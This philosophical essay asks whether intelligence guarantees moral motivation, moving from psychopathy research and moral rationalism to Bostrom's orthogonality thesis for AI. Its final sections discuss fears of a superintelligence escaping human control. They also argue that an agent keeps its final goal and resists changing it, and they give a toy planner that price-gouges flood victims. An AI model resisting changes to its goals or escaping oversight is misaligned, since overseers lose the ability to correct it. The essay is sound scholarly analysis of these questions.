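# Intelligence and the capacity to be moral: psychopathy, empathy training in prisons, and machines

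## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Moral philosophers, psychiatrists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether intelligence brings with it the capacity to be moral. Some philosophers hold that an agent who reasons well enough will see what is right and be moved to do it. Others think an agent could reason superbly and remain indifferent to everyone else's suffering. Much of the modern debate draws on the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's description of psychopaths in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), which is based on case histories from his hospital practice.

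About an eighth of Cleckley's patients at a state hospital in Georgia fitted no existing diagnosis, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*. They talked pleasantly and passed mental examinations, yet their records showed that they could not lead normal lives. One of them, a boxer and army veteran whom Cleckley calls Max, modelled religious figures out of chewed bread, presented them to the staff and declared himself an artist. The hospital then granted his requests for leave to buy paints, a private room to use as a studio, and finally parole. After his release, Max got into a bar fight and beat his wife.

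Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* quotes at length a passage in which Cleckley describes what he thought such patients lacked. Goodness, evil, love and horror have for the patient "no actual meaning, no power to move him". It is "as though he were colorblind, despite his sharp intelligence", to this side of life, and nobody can explain it to him because nothing in his experience is comparable. A colour-blind man can judge distances and tell light from dark as well as anyone, but sharper focus would not let him see red. If moral value is like colour in this respect, greater intelligence would not help Cleckley's patient either, and intellect and morality are separate capacities.

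But the comparison combines a claim about what the patient understands ("no actual meaning") with one about what he cares about ("no power to move him"). Cleckley adds that the patient cannot see that other people are moved, which seems hard to reconcile with Max's talent for manipulating the hospital staff. A colour-blind driver can stop at every red light by learning that red is the top lamp. A person might likewise learn which acts are wrong without having whatever makes wrongness matter to other people.

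### Three questions in one

It helps to split the question into three. Does intelligence guarantee *moral competence*, the ability to recognise, predict and explain which acts count as right or wrong? Does it guarantee *moral motivation*, being moved to act by moral considerations such as another's suffering? Does it guarantee *moral agency*, the status of an agent that can act for moral reasons and be held responsible?

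A swindler who sells worthless pensions to widows may have competence without motivation. She can tell which of her lies are cruellest, predict which ones a jury would punish hardest, and explain why. She uses this knowledge to choose her victims and cover her tracks, and none of it makes her reluctant to defraud them.

Whether she is also a moral agent is a separate question. Most people would readily blame her, reasoning that she knew what she was doing. Someone might object that it makes no sense to blame a person who cannot be moved by moral reasons, even if there is a good case for locking her up. Motivation is not enough for moral agency either. A toddler who gives her blanket to a crying baby is responding to another's distress, but nobody holds toddlers responsible for very much.

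Some philosophers do not accept that the swindler could exist as described. *Moral internalism* is the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation not to do it. Externalists deny this. Their standard example, as Wonderly explains in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, is the "rational amoralist", who understands what morality requires but does not care. Internalists such as Michael Smith reply that such people do not really make moral judgements. On this view, when the swindler calls her lie "wrong", she means only that other people call it wrong. Smith's own version of internalism is weaker than the definition above. He holds that someone who judges an act wrong will either have some motivation not to do it or be practically irrational. This allows for a swindler who judges sincerely and does not care, but it counts her as irrational.

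The definition of competence above requires only the ability to recognise, predict and explain wrongs, so that it does not prejudge this dispute. The swindler meets it whether or not she sincerely judges those acts to be wrong. A definition on which nobody understands wrongness without feeling moved to avoid it would merge the first two questions and settle the dispute without argument.

### Intelligence and empathy

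*Intelligence* has two senses in this debate. For people, it means the general ability that cognitive tests measure. People who do well on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing visual patterns, and an IQ score summarises their overall performance. Psychologists designed these tests for people, so for machines *intelligence* means the ability to achieve goals across many settings.

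The difference between the two senses of intelligence matters for people as well. Wonderly repeats the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare's case of a man who wanted to buy beer on his way to a party but had forgotten his wallet. He did not feel like walking back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. A man like that may do well on an IQ test, but he is bad at getting what he wants over longer periods. Cleckley saw the same problem in his patients, and in the 1976 preface to *The Mask of Sanity* he described abilities "excellent at the only levels where we can formally test them", which the patient cannot use consistently for sane purposes and which regularly work towards his own ruin. So it is fairly safe to call these patients intelligent in the first sense, but doubtful in the second.

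*Empathy* also covers two things. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person thinks or feels. *Affective empathy* is responding to another person's feeling with a matching one. A torturer who knows what will frighten his prisoner has a lot of cognitive empathy, and so does a good con artist. In his colour-blindness passage, Cleckley describes his patient as lacking both kinds, although manipulating people would seem to require some cognitive empathy. Affective empathy is not the same as moral motivation, since a passer-by may feel an injured stranger's distress keenly and cross the road to get rid of the feeling.

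### From Rush to Hare

The idea of a disorder that spares the intellect and damages the moral sense predates Cleckley. Sackris traces it to Benjamin Rush, a physician and professor of chemistry in Philadelphia, who lectured in 1786 on how physical causes affect the moral faculty. The lecture was printed as *An oration, delivered before the American Philosophical Society*. Nautilus, a science magazine, quotes his definition of that faculty as a power of "distinguishing and choosing" good and evil. This definition combines competence and motivation in a single faculty, and the two have been hard to separate since. Rush used the term *anomia*, and later "moral derangement", for an inability to tell right from wrong in someone whose other mental powers are sound. His example was Servin, a prodigy in science and art with no grasp of laws or moral norms.

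Early in the nineteenth century, the French physician Philippe Pinel (2020, in English translation) asked whether mania could exist without any disturbance of the understanding. He thought it could, and called the condition *manie sans délire*, mania without delirium. Histories of psychopathy usually start with Pinel or mention him early, but his patients only loosely resemble Cleckley's. The dominant feature of Pinel's cases was explosive violence, and his patients lacked the charm that Cleckley described.

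The category then widened as the British physician J. C. Prichard wrote of "moral insanity" and the German psychiatrist J. L. Koch of "psychopathic inferiority". Together, these labels covered addictions, mood disorders, psychosis and even intellectual disability. Emil Kraepelin's "swindlers", persuasive and disloyal people who ran up debts and specialised in fraud, are much closer to the modern picture of psychopathy, though he also called several other types "psychopathic".

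Cleckley wanted to separate one kind of patient from this jumble. He drew up 16 criteria from his case histories. Some describe the mask, such as the absence of delusions and nervousness. Others describe reckless, pointless misconduct, and the rest describe shallow feeling, insincerity and an incapacity for love. He believed that these patients failed to grasp moral value because they lacked emotion. He borrowed the term "semantic" from a form of aphasia (a language disorder) to describe their condition, because he thought they had the words but not their meaning.

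Cleckley's list of criteria for psychopathy begins with superficial charm and good "intelligence". He also called the psychopath "usually more clever than the average person" (quoted in Bate, Boduszek and colleagues, 2014, *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*). His cases cannot support that general claim, because he counted good intelligence among the signs of the disorder and so would naturally find it in the people he diagnosed. Bate and colleagues also report that Hare and his colleague Craig Neumann concluded there is little reason to believe that psychopathic people are cleverer than others. The philosophical argument, however, requires only someone of ordinary intelligence whose moral capacities fall far below his intellectual ones.

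Hare turned Cleckley's description of psychopaths into a measuring instrument and moved its use from hospitals to prisons. The new setting changed how psychopaths were described. Many of Cleckley's patients caused chaos without much malice, and he saw them as seriously disabled people whom psychiatry had forgotten. Hare was writing about convicted offenders, and in a popular 1993 book he called psychopaths "social predators". Most of the evidence about psychopathy and morality has come from prisoners, which limits how far it applies to the charming businessmen and physicians among Cleckley's milder cases.

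### What a psychopathy score measures

*Psychopathy*, as researchers now use the word, is a cluster of personality traits marked by callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial conduct. Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or *PCL-R*, has 20 items. An assessor interviews the person, reads the institutional and criminal records, and scores each item 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it partly applies and 2 if it clearly applies. Totals run from 0 to 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 25 or 30, according to *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's summary of a 2025 review by the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues. Wonderly puts the average person's score at about 4 and the share of psychopaths in the population at under one per cent. Among the male prisoners Hare tested, the share was 20 per cent.

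The items fall into two broad factors. Eight describe emotional and interpersonal traits, such as glib charm, grandiosity, habitual lying, lack of remorse and callousness. Most of the others describe an impulsive and antisocial way of life, including irresponsibility, poor control of temper, juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record.

The eight emotional and interpersonal items yield at most 16 points, so a cold and manipulative accountant who has never broken a rule will fall well short of the threshold. Yet an offender who scores zero on all four items that deal with emotion and conscience (remorse, shallow feeling, callousness or lack of empathy, and refusal to accept responsibility) can still reach 32 on the remaining 16 items. This profile is possible but would be unusual, because the two factors tend to rise together. Two people with the same total may therefore differ a good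 deal in the traits that interest philosophers.

A more awkward problem with using the scores as evidence is that the assessor rates lack of empathy and lack of remorse as part of the test. A clinician who gives a prisoner full marks on those items has already judged that the prisoner lacks empathy and remorse, and that judgement goes into the total. Using a high total as evidence that the prisoner lacks empathy therefore counts the clinician's opinion twice. Only a test that does not depend on the checklist could show that the opinion was right.

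The threshold for calling someone a psychopath is also a convention, because most statistical studies find that psychopathic traits vary by degree across the population, with no natural break between psychopaths and everyone else. Some researchers also doubt that the diagnosis picks out a single disorder. The phrase "people with high psychopathy scores" is clumsier than "psychopaths", but it describes only what an assessor has recorded.

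Psychopathy is different from psychosis, though the two are often confused. People with a psychosis such as schizophrenia may have delusions or hear voices, whereas one of Cleckley's criteria for psychopathy is the absence of delusions and irrational thinking. If psychopathy did involve losing touch with reality, we could learn nothing from it about whether a sound intellect guarantees morality.

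Psychopathy also differs from *antisocial personality disorder*, which, unlike psychopathy, is an official diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's manual. The diagnosis is based mainly on conduct, such as repeated lawbreaking, deceit and aggression. Lack of remorse is one of the criteria, but a person can meet the definition without it. Far more people have antisocial personality disorder than psychopathy. The New Republic traces the popular claim that one American in 25 is a "sociopath" to research on antisocial personality disorder, and that figure is several times the usual estimate for psychopathy.

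### Three positions

*Moral rationalism* is the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so reason can discover them and move us to act on them. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *Sentimentalism* is the view that moral judgement depends on emotion.

The second and third positions are compatible, and Cleckley's patient seems to support both. He is harder for the rationalist to account for, who has to explain how someone can lose his morality while keeping his reason. But the rationalist can question how much reason the patient has kept, since he would rather rob a petrol station than walk home for his wallet.

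## The view that reason leads to morality

Socrates would have blamed the petrol station robbery on ignorance. In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation), he argues that someone who really knows what is good and bad will never act against that knowledge. Most people, he complains, think of knowledge as a slave that any passion can drag about, and believe that a man can know what is best and still do something else because pleasure, fear or anger overcomes him.

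Socrates starts by assuming that pleasure is the good and pain the bad. Protagoras, the teacher he is arguing with, is wary of this at first, but neither of them can think of anything else that would make health good or poverty bad. When a man eats something he knows will make him ill, people say he knowingly does what is bad because pleasure overcame him. But if pleasure and good are the same thing, then he does what is bad because good overcame him, which sounds absurd. It can only mean that he accepted a large evil later in exchange for a small good now. Nobody would make that trade if he saw the true sizes of both, so the man must have misjudged them. Pleasures look bigger when they are near, just as objects do, and he lacked an art of measurement to correct for this. Plato has Socrates conclude that no one willingly goes after what he thinks is evil.

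This assumes that correcting the estimate also removes the temptation. A smoker may know the risks precisely and still smoke. Socrates says that measurement would make the false appearance "ineffective", but his opponents deny exactly that.

A bigger gap for our purposes is that the man is measuring his own pleasures and pains. The robber measured badly, since he would have been better off walking home for his wallet than going to prison over a beer. But the pension swindler measures well if she enjoys the widows' money and is never caught. Even if Socrates is right that no one knowingly does what is worse for himself, he still has to show that wronging other people is worse for the wrongdoer. Plato argues this in the *Republic*, where the just man is happy and the unjust man miserable, but that is much harder to believe.

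### Kant and the false promise

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant asks what reason demands of any rational being, whatever it wants. He thinks that rational beings other than humans, if there are any, ought not to lie either. He does not try to show that wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, and he grants that a lying promise might suit the liar's interests for the rest of his life.

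Many requirements of reason depend on what you want, and Kant calls these hypothetical imperatives. If you want to be fit, for example, you ought to exercise, but that requirement lapses if you stop caring about fitness. A moral requirement does not lapse when you lose interest, so it has to be a *categorical* imperative, one that depends on no aim. Kant thinks its content follows from this alone. Without a particular aim to serve, the imperative can only require that your *maxim*, the principle you act on, be fit to serve as a law for everyone. He concludes that you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law.

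Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money. He knows that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay the loan, and that he will never be able to. His maxim is roughly that when he is short of money, he will borrow it and promise to pay it back, though he knows he never will. If everyone in need did this, as if by a law of nature, lenders would know that such promises meant nothing and would laugh at them, and nobody could get a loan by promising. The man therefore cannot will that everyone act on his maxim while also willing to get money by acting on it himself. Kant's objection is that the man's plan works only if most other people do not follow it, not that a world where everyone followed it would be unpleasant.

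Other maxims fail in a different way. A comfortable man decides to harm nobody and help nobody. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone lived like this, and might even do better than it does now, when people talk about sympathy and cheat each other. But the man cannot will that everyone live this way, because he may one day need help and would have no hope of getting it. This argument seems weaker than the one in the first case, since a man who was rich and tough enough might accept that risk.

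The swindler can reply that she does not want her maxim to become a universal law. She wants everyone else to stay honest, so that widows keep trusting people who sell pensions. Kant expects this reply. He writes that when we do wrong, we want the rule to hold in general but make an exception for ourselves. If we weighed everything from the standpoint of reason alone, we would find a contradiction in our own will, but since we also look at the matter from the standpoint of our inclinations, there is "actually no contradiction here".

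So the swindler contradicts herself only if she has to adopt a standpoint from which her own case is not special, and an egoist will ask why she has to. Kant says he has so far shown only what duty would require if it exists, and he leaves the proof that it exists to the last part of the book. Michael Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, accepts something close to Kant's conclusion about treating people as ends, but says he does not understand the argument for it well enough to evaluate it.

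### Gewirth's argument from action

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to start from something that even an egoist cannot give up, namely that he acts for purposes. He made the argument at length in *Reason and Morality* (1978), and Gewirth's *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* restates it in reply to his critics. By freedom he means control of one's behaviour through unforced choice. Well-being covers the other things a person needs in order to act successfully, beginning with staying alive. In the first person, the argument goes roughly like this:

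1. I act for some purpose, which I regard as good, though not necessarily as morally good.
2. I cannot achieve this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
3. Suppose I deny that I have a right to them. Then I also deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone.
4. In that case other people may take them away, and it is permissible for me to go without them.
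5. This contradicts step 2, so I have to claim a right to freedom and well-being.
6. My ground for claiming the right is that I am an agent with purposes. This is equally true of every other agent, so I must accept that they all have the same right.

Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires each agent to act in accord with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as his own. The rights are only *prudential* up to step 5, meaning that the agent claims them for the sake of his own purposes. They become moral at step 6.

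Gewirth argues that an egoist cannot claim his right on narrower grounds, such as being cleverer than everyone else. The egoist would then have to accept that he would have no right if he were stupid, whereas the first five steps apply to any agent, stupid or not. Having purposes that one wants to fulfil, unlike ability, is not a matter of degree, so on this argument a genius has no greater right to freedom than anyone else.

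Steps 3 to 5 seem to me less secure than they look on the page, and chess is a good way to see why.

A chess player who says "I must keep my queen" means it, but she does not think her opponent does anything wrong by taking it. The egoist can treat his freedom in the same way, fighting to keep it without claiming a right to it. Gewirth argues that even an egoist who refuses to talk about rights must accept, if someone threatens his life, that he ought to do whatever will save it. From this, Gewirth says, the egoist must conclude that he ought to be free to do it, and therefore that other people ought not to stop him. But the chess player ought to move her queen out of danger, and it does not follow that her opponent ought to let her.

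Even if the egoist does claim the right, *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (Bauhn, 2024) collects several objections to the last step. James Sterba argues that if everyone has a prudential right to freedom, then each person ought to look after his own freedom, and need look after other people's only when doing so benefits him. R. M. Hare objected that what other people prudentially ought to do is whatever serves their interests, not the agent's. Gewirth answered that Hare had put the word "prudentially" in the wrong place, since the agent demands, for his own purposes, that other people leave him alone. This clarifies the agent's claim but makes the egoist's position easier, because he can agree that you have as much reason to make your demand as he has to make his, and still see no reason to comply with yours.

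Bauhn's own answer is that a prudent person thinks about her whole life. She does not know what purposes she will have in twenty years, so she comes to identify with a "generic agent" who wants whatever agents in general need, and such an agent must grant the same rights to everyone. It is plausible that a prudent person would plan for purposes she cannot yet foresee. But she can do this without granting others the same rights, just as she can save for a retirement she cannot yet picture without saving for her neighbour's.

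### What fully rational people would want

Smith's earlier book, *The Moral Problem* (1994), begins with what moral judgements mean. On his account, to judge that an act is right is to judge that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. The philosopher Chris Zarpentine explains that a fully rational person, in Smith's sense, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith takes these conditions from Bernard Williams and adds that a fully rational person must also try to bring their desires under general principles that justify them, which may mean losing some desires and acquiring others.

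This would explain why moral judgements tend to motivate people. Someone who believes they would want to give blood if they were thinking clearly, but has no desire to, is falling short by their own standards.

An egoist could accept all this and add that, when he thinks clearly, he wants only his own good. Smith rules this out by requiring *convergence*. In his view, moral facts exist only if all fully rational beings, including merely possible ones, would end up with the same desires about what to do. Otherwise, what is right would depend on what people happened to want. Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith justifies neither the demand for convergence nor his confidence that it would happen.

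Gilbert Harman's counterexample was a successful criminal who cares nothing for his victims and seems to make no mistake in reasoning. Smith accused such a person of intellectual arrogance for trusting, without good reason, his own opinion about what rational people would want over nearly everyone else's. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* rejects this reply and points out that Smith's condition of agreement among rational people is demanding, since a single rational dissenter would defeat it if the agreement had to be unanimous.

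Smith now calls his attempt to vindicate morality in that book a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, one a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. Each puts his own views in order, considers the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. We can't pick out the ideal reasoner as the one who reaches the moral truth, because we were supposed to learn the moral truth from the agreement of ideal reasoners. Smith's charge of arrogance has the same problem. Both philosophers are decent people, so convergence is in doubt even without considering the criminal.

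Smith still defends rationalism, and now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good parasite is good at getting nourishment from its host, and a good agent is good at forming beliefs and satisfying its desires. But a parasite can be excellent of its kind at its host's expense, which makes the comparison awkward. Smith needs to explain why an excellent agent could not exploit other agents in the same way.

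### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) begins with our ancestors, who, like other social animals, helped their kin and those who returned favours. Then they learned to reason, which Singer compares to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. The people who first counted by cutting notches in a stick did not know that this would lead to square roots and calculus, but each step followed from the ones before.

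He thinks ethics developed in a similar way. If a woman says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers, the others will ask what the difference is, and "because I gain by it" will not persuade them. She might say that she deserves more because she is a great warrior. Then she has to accept that anyone who fights as well should get as much, and that her own share should shrink when her skill fades. Even if she is cynical, she now has to argue in terms that apply to everyone. Once people accept that their own interests do not count for more just because they are theirs, they can ask whether the interests of their family or tribe should count for more. Singer thinks this eventually leads to giving equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

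He takes seriously the rival principle that everyone ought to pursue their own interests, which applies to everyone alike and does not contradict itself. But he sees no reason for a group to adopt something so potentially disastrous, and defenders who say it is true whatever the consequences need a mysterious realm of moral facts to make it true. Equal consideration may not be the only alternative, however. The nut gatherers might just agree not to take each other's nuts, without weighing anyone's interests, and they might not extend the agreement to the tribe across the river.

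Singer also says explicitly that he is asking what morality a group would choose, not what it is rational for one person to do, which he discusses separately. The nut thief can argue for a fair rule at the meeting and still steal at night. Singer expects rational, social beings even in a "remote galaxy" to develop standards that tend towards impartiality. He may be right, but individuals could still break those standards.

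In an interview on Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll's website, Singer says he came to accept the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's view that we can make rational judgements from "the point of view of the universe". Singer thinks this gives moral judgements some objectivity.

### From moral truths to a moral superintelligence

*Moral realism* is the view that there are moral truths which do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If it is correct, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to discover these truths, as it discovers truths in mathematics. If internalism is also correct, the agent will be motivated by what it discovers. A *superintelligence*, a machine far more intelligent than any human, would then become moral even if nobody had designed it to be.

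Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, defends a version of this argument. He gives moral realism a probability of about 85 per cent and the orthogonality thesis about 50 per cent. His main example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt and that he is the one who will suffer, yet his preference seems irrational. Bentham's Bulldog infers that a vastly more intelligent being would not have such a preference, and would also see that happiness is worth pursuing and that filling the world with paperclips is not.

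The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments that this treats two kinds of rationality as one. *Procedural* rationality includes weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, and roughly corresponds to intelligence. *Substantive* rationality means responding correctly to reasons, which is closer to wisdom. The man who ignores Tuesdays may have plenty of procedural rationality but very little substantive rationality. Chappell pictures possible beliefs as a huge spider's web with many coherent clusters. Reasoning takes us from wherever we start towards a nearby cluster, and nothing identifies the true one. Bentham's Bulldog replies that reasoning also lets us grasp new truths, as it does in mathematics. But false mathematics tends to lead to contradictions, whereas false moral views, as Chappell says, do not seem incoherent.

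Internalism does not guarantee good conduct either. The strong version implies only that someone who judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it, which a stronger desire may outweigh. Smith's weaker version allows that an irrational agent may have no such motivation. The philosopher Leonard Dung has argued that internalism does not support the prediction.

The egoist can also point out that the man in Parfit's example will feel the pain himself. When Tuesday comes, he will wish he had chosen differently, whereas someone who hurts a stranger may never have cause to regret it. Bentham's Bulldog relies here on another of Parfit's arguments, that the distinction between oneself and other people is arbitrary, and admits that this argument is controversial.

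### Ideal rationality and measured intelligence

Kant recognised that a villain can be clever. He begins the first section of the *Groundwork* by saying that understanding, wit and judgement can become extremely evil if the will that uses them is not good, and that a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable. Smith's fully rational person knows every relevant truth, which no actual person does. Kant and Smith are making claims about *ideal* rationality, and an IQ test does not measure whether people have examined their desires or make exceptions for themselves.

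A rationalist can therefore accept that some clever people do wrong, just as brilliant mathematicians sometimes publish mistaken proofs. Bentham's Bulldog replies to the example of intelligent psychopaths that caring about others may require following a difficult argument and then acting on it, and that most people are weak-willed. Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom go further and argue that psychopaths reason badly about what to do.

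On this reply, no actual wrongdoer counts against the claim that fully rational agents are moral, so the rationalist has to define full rationality without including morality. If being fully rational means responding correctly to every reason, including moral ones, then fully rational agents are moral by definition, and we learn nothing about what greater intelligence will do. If it means only being consistent, well informed and good at planning, the claim is more interesting, but a patient and careful egoist seems to count as fully rational.

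A rationalist could expect at most a tendency for people with higher measured intelligence to be more moral. A person who is good at following arguments may be quicker to notice that she is making an exception for herself, but she may also be quicker to think of a reason to justify it.

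## The view that intelligence and goals are independent

Socrates complained that most people think of knowledge as a slave that any passion can drag about. David Hume defended the popular view in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires, aversions and emotions of every kind, including very calm ones.

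On Hume's account, we use reason to work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to discover what causes what. Neither use gives us an aim. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to settle a debt. Learning that a berry causes vomiting will keep you from eating it only if you want to avoid vomiting.

Hume also argues that no passion is in itself contrary to reason. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but passions such as anger and thirst represent nothing, so reason cannot contradict them. A passion is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or when we choose means that will not work. A man who longs for a piece of fruit, for example, stops wanting it once you convince him that it tastes bad. But without such a mistake, Hume says, it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole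 world" to a scratched finger, or for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

Hume argues that some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reasoning. This would explain why people often feel that their reason has overruled a desire. For example, a woman who hands in a lost wallet after a moment's thought may credit her reason even though benevolence moved her.

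Hume's argument requires the claim that reasoning cannot give us a new desire unless the new desire serves one we already have. This is stronger than the claim that nobody acts without some desire, which Michael Smith has also defended. Smith denies the stronger claim. He thinks that a rational person who comes to believe she would want to give blood if she were thinking clearly will acquire that desire. Hume rules this out by limiting reason to the two functions he gives it, but Kant and Smith dispute that limit.

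### Bostrom's thesis

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied a similar idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that an agent with almost any final goal could have "more or less any level of intelligence". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it buys. Orthogonal axes meet at right angles. Bostrom has in mind a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent.

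Nick Bostrom thinks the independence of intelligence and goals surprises us because all the intelligent agents we know are human. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the bawdy television comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind need not share any of the concerns that evolution gave them both. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to maximise the number of paperclips.

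Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He deliberately avoids the word "rationality". Parfit's man who ignores his pains on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, since a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. So Kant, who thought a villain could be clever, could accept the thesis without giving up anything he says about reason.

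The thesis does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate us by themselves. Even if some beliefs can, an agent with a strong enough desire to make paperclips might keep making them, because that desire would outweigh any motivation from its moral beliefs.

The phrase "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or enough processing power to use it in decisions. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence* (2013), says outright that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He also excludes goals so complex that the agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was. He restricts the thesis to the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible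 complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

Both versions are claims about what is possible, so intelligent agents could usually behave well even if the thesis is true. Similarly, tall people tend to be better at basketball, even though a seven-foot man can be hopeless at it. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choice. The thesis also does not limit moral competence, because an agent that cares only about paperclips might know everything there is to know about right and wrong.

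### Two planners with the same forecast

Suppose two computer planners each control a lorry carrying 100 flood pumps. One aims to protect as many houses as possible, and the other to make as much money as possible. They use the same model of the river and are equally good at predicting the results of each plan. Each lorry can reach either of two villages, East and West, which each have 100 houses that need one pump apiece.

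The model gives East a 20 per cent chance of flooding and West a 60 per cent chance. The relief planner expects to protect 20 houses if it goes to East and 60 if it goes to West. The sales planner can charge £200 a pump, but people will buy only if there is a flood, so it expects £4,000 from East and £12,000 from West. Both send their lorries to West, and someone watching could not tell which planner had which goal.

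Suppose both planners' models improve in the same way and now predict that if West floods, the only road in will go under water several hours before the houses do. The relief planner sends its lorry early, while the road is open. The sales planner does the same, but it also works out that no rival seller will be able to follow, so it can charge £1,000 a pump. Only 30 of the 100 households can afford that, but the expected revenue is 0.6 × 30 × £1,000 = £18,000, so the sales planner raises its price. The expected number of houses it protects falls from 60 to 18.

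Each planner chooses the act *a* with the highest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all possible outcomes *o*. P is the probability of an outcome given the act, and U is how much the planner values that outcome. A better forecast changes P, and a better search finds acts that the planner had missed, but neither changes U. The sales planner may predict that newspapers will condemn it for profiteering, and it will lower the price if the scandal would cost it more than £6,000. Its moral knowledge affects its choice only by helping it predict the consequences.

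### Armstrong's defence

In this example, the goal is in a separate part of the machine, where a programmer could replace it. Armstrong grants that the thesis is trivially true of such machines. He also grants that neural networks and humans do not work this way, so he looks for arguments that do not rely on the separation.

One argument for this view is that human goals already vary enormously. If we could build a machine with human-level intelligence, the argument goes, we could probably build one with any goal that some human being has had, including the goals of saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed public executions. We could then use rewards to push those goals further. The 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence* adds that people will use their full ability for goals that are not their own. For example, someone may competently organise the logistics of a genocide just for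 the salary.

*Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that wanting to do something for its own sake is almost never much harder than doing it for money. You might learn carpentry because you need a table, while your neighbour learns it because she enjoys it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* treats this as the strong form of the thesis, according to which a paperclip maximiser need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in its self-reflection. The weak form claims only that such an agent exists somewhere among all possible designs.

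Armstrong's draft also describes an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions about the world. A less intelligent machine with any goal could ask the Oracle what each possible act would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. If only moral agents could be superintelligent, nobody could build an Oracle, because connecting it to an immoral user would produce an immoral superintelligence. But any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its acts, and it would be strange if this ability worked only for some goals.

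Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient agent could have. A society that spent a million years trying to build an efficient agent with that goal would fail, and no training or evolution could produce one. He lists seven such consequences and calls them all extraordinarily strong claims. But as he admits, most of them follow from the first, so the length of the list adds little to his argument.

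A commenter on the draft suggested a way the thesis might fail. An agent might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that ability might lead every agent that has it to the same goal. Armstrong replied that nobody knows enough about philosophical ability to call this likely. The commenter answered that calling it very unlikely would require just as much knowledge, which seems fair.

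### Dung on whether a superintelligence must be moral

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung defends the thesis against two objections. One is that moral thinking and intelligence depend on each other. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common basis, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If so, a machine's moral sensitivity would be hard to remove without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

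In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) accept that instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal, can serve any goal. But they argue that people who fear a superintelligence will escape human control usually imagine it having general intelligence, like ours but greater. Human beings can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to question whether it was worth doing, and a more intelligent being should be able to question its goals too.

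Dung replies that these objections concern moral competence, whereas the thesis concerns motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider its goal but would have no motive to change it, because there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. Dung gives a football example in a summary for the blog New Work in Philosophy. If you want your team to win, you have a reason to keep that desire, since without it you might join the other side. Bostrom had made the same argument and listed exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to win other people's trust, or because it already wanted to become compassionate.

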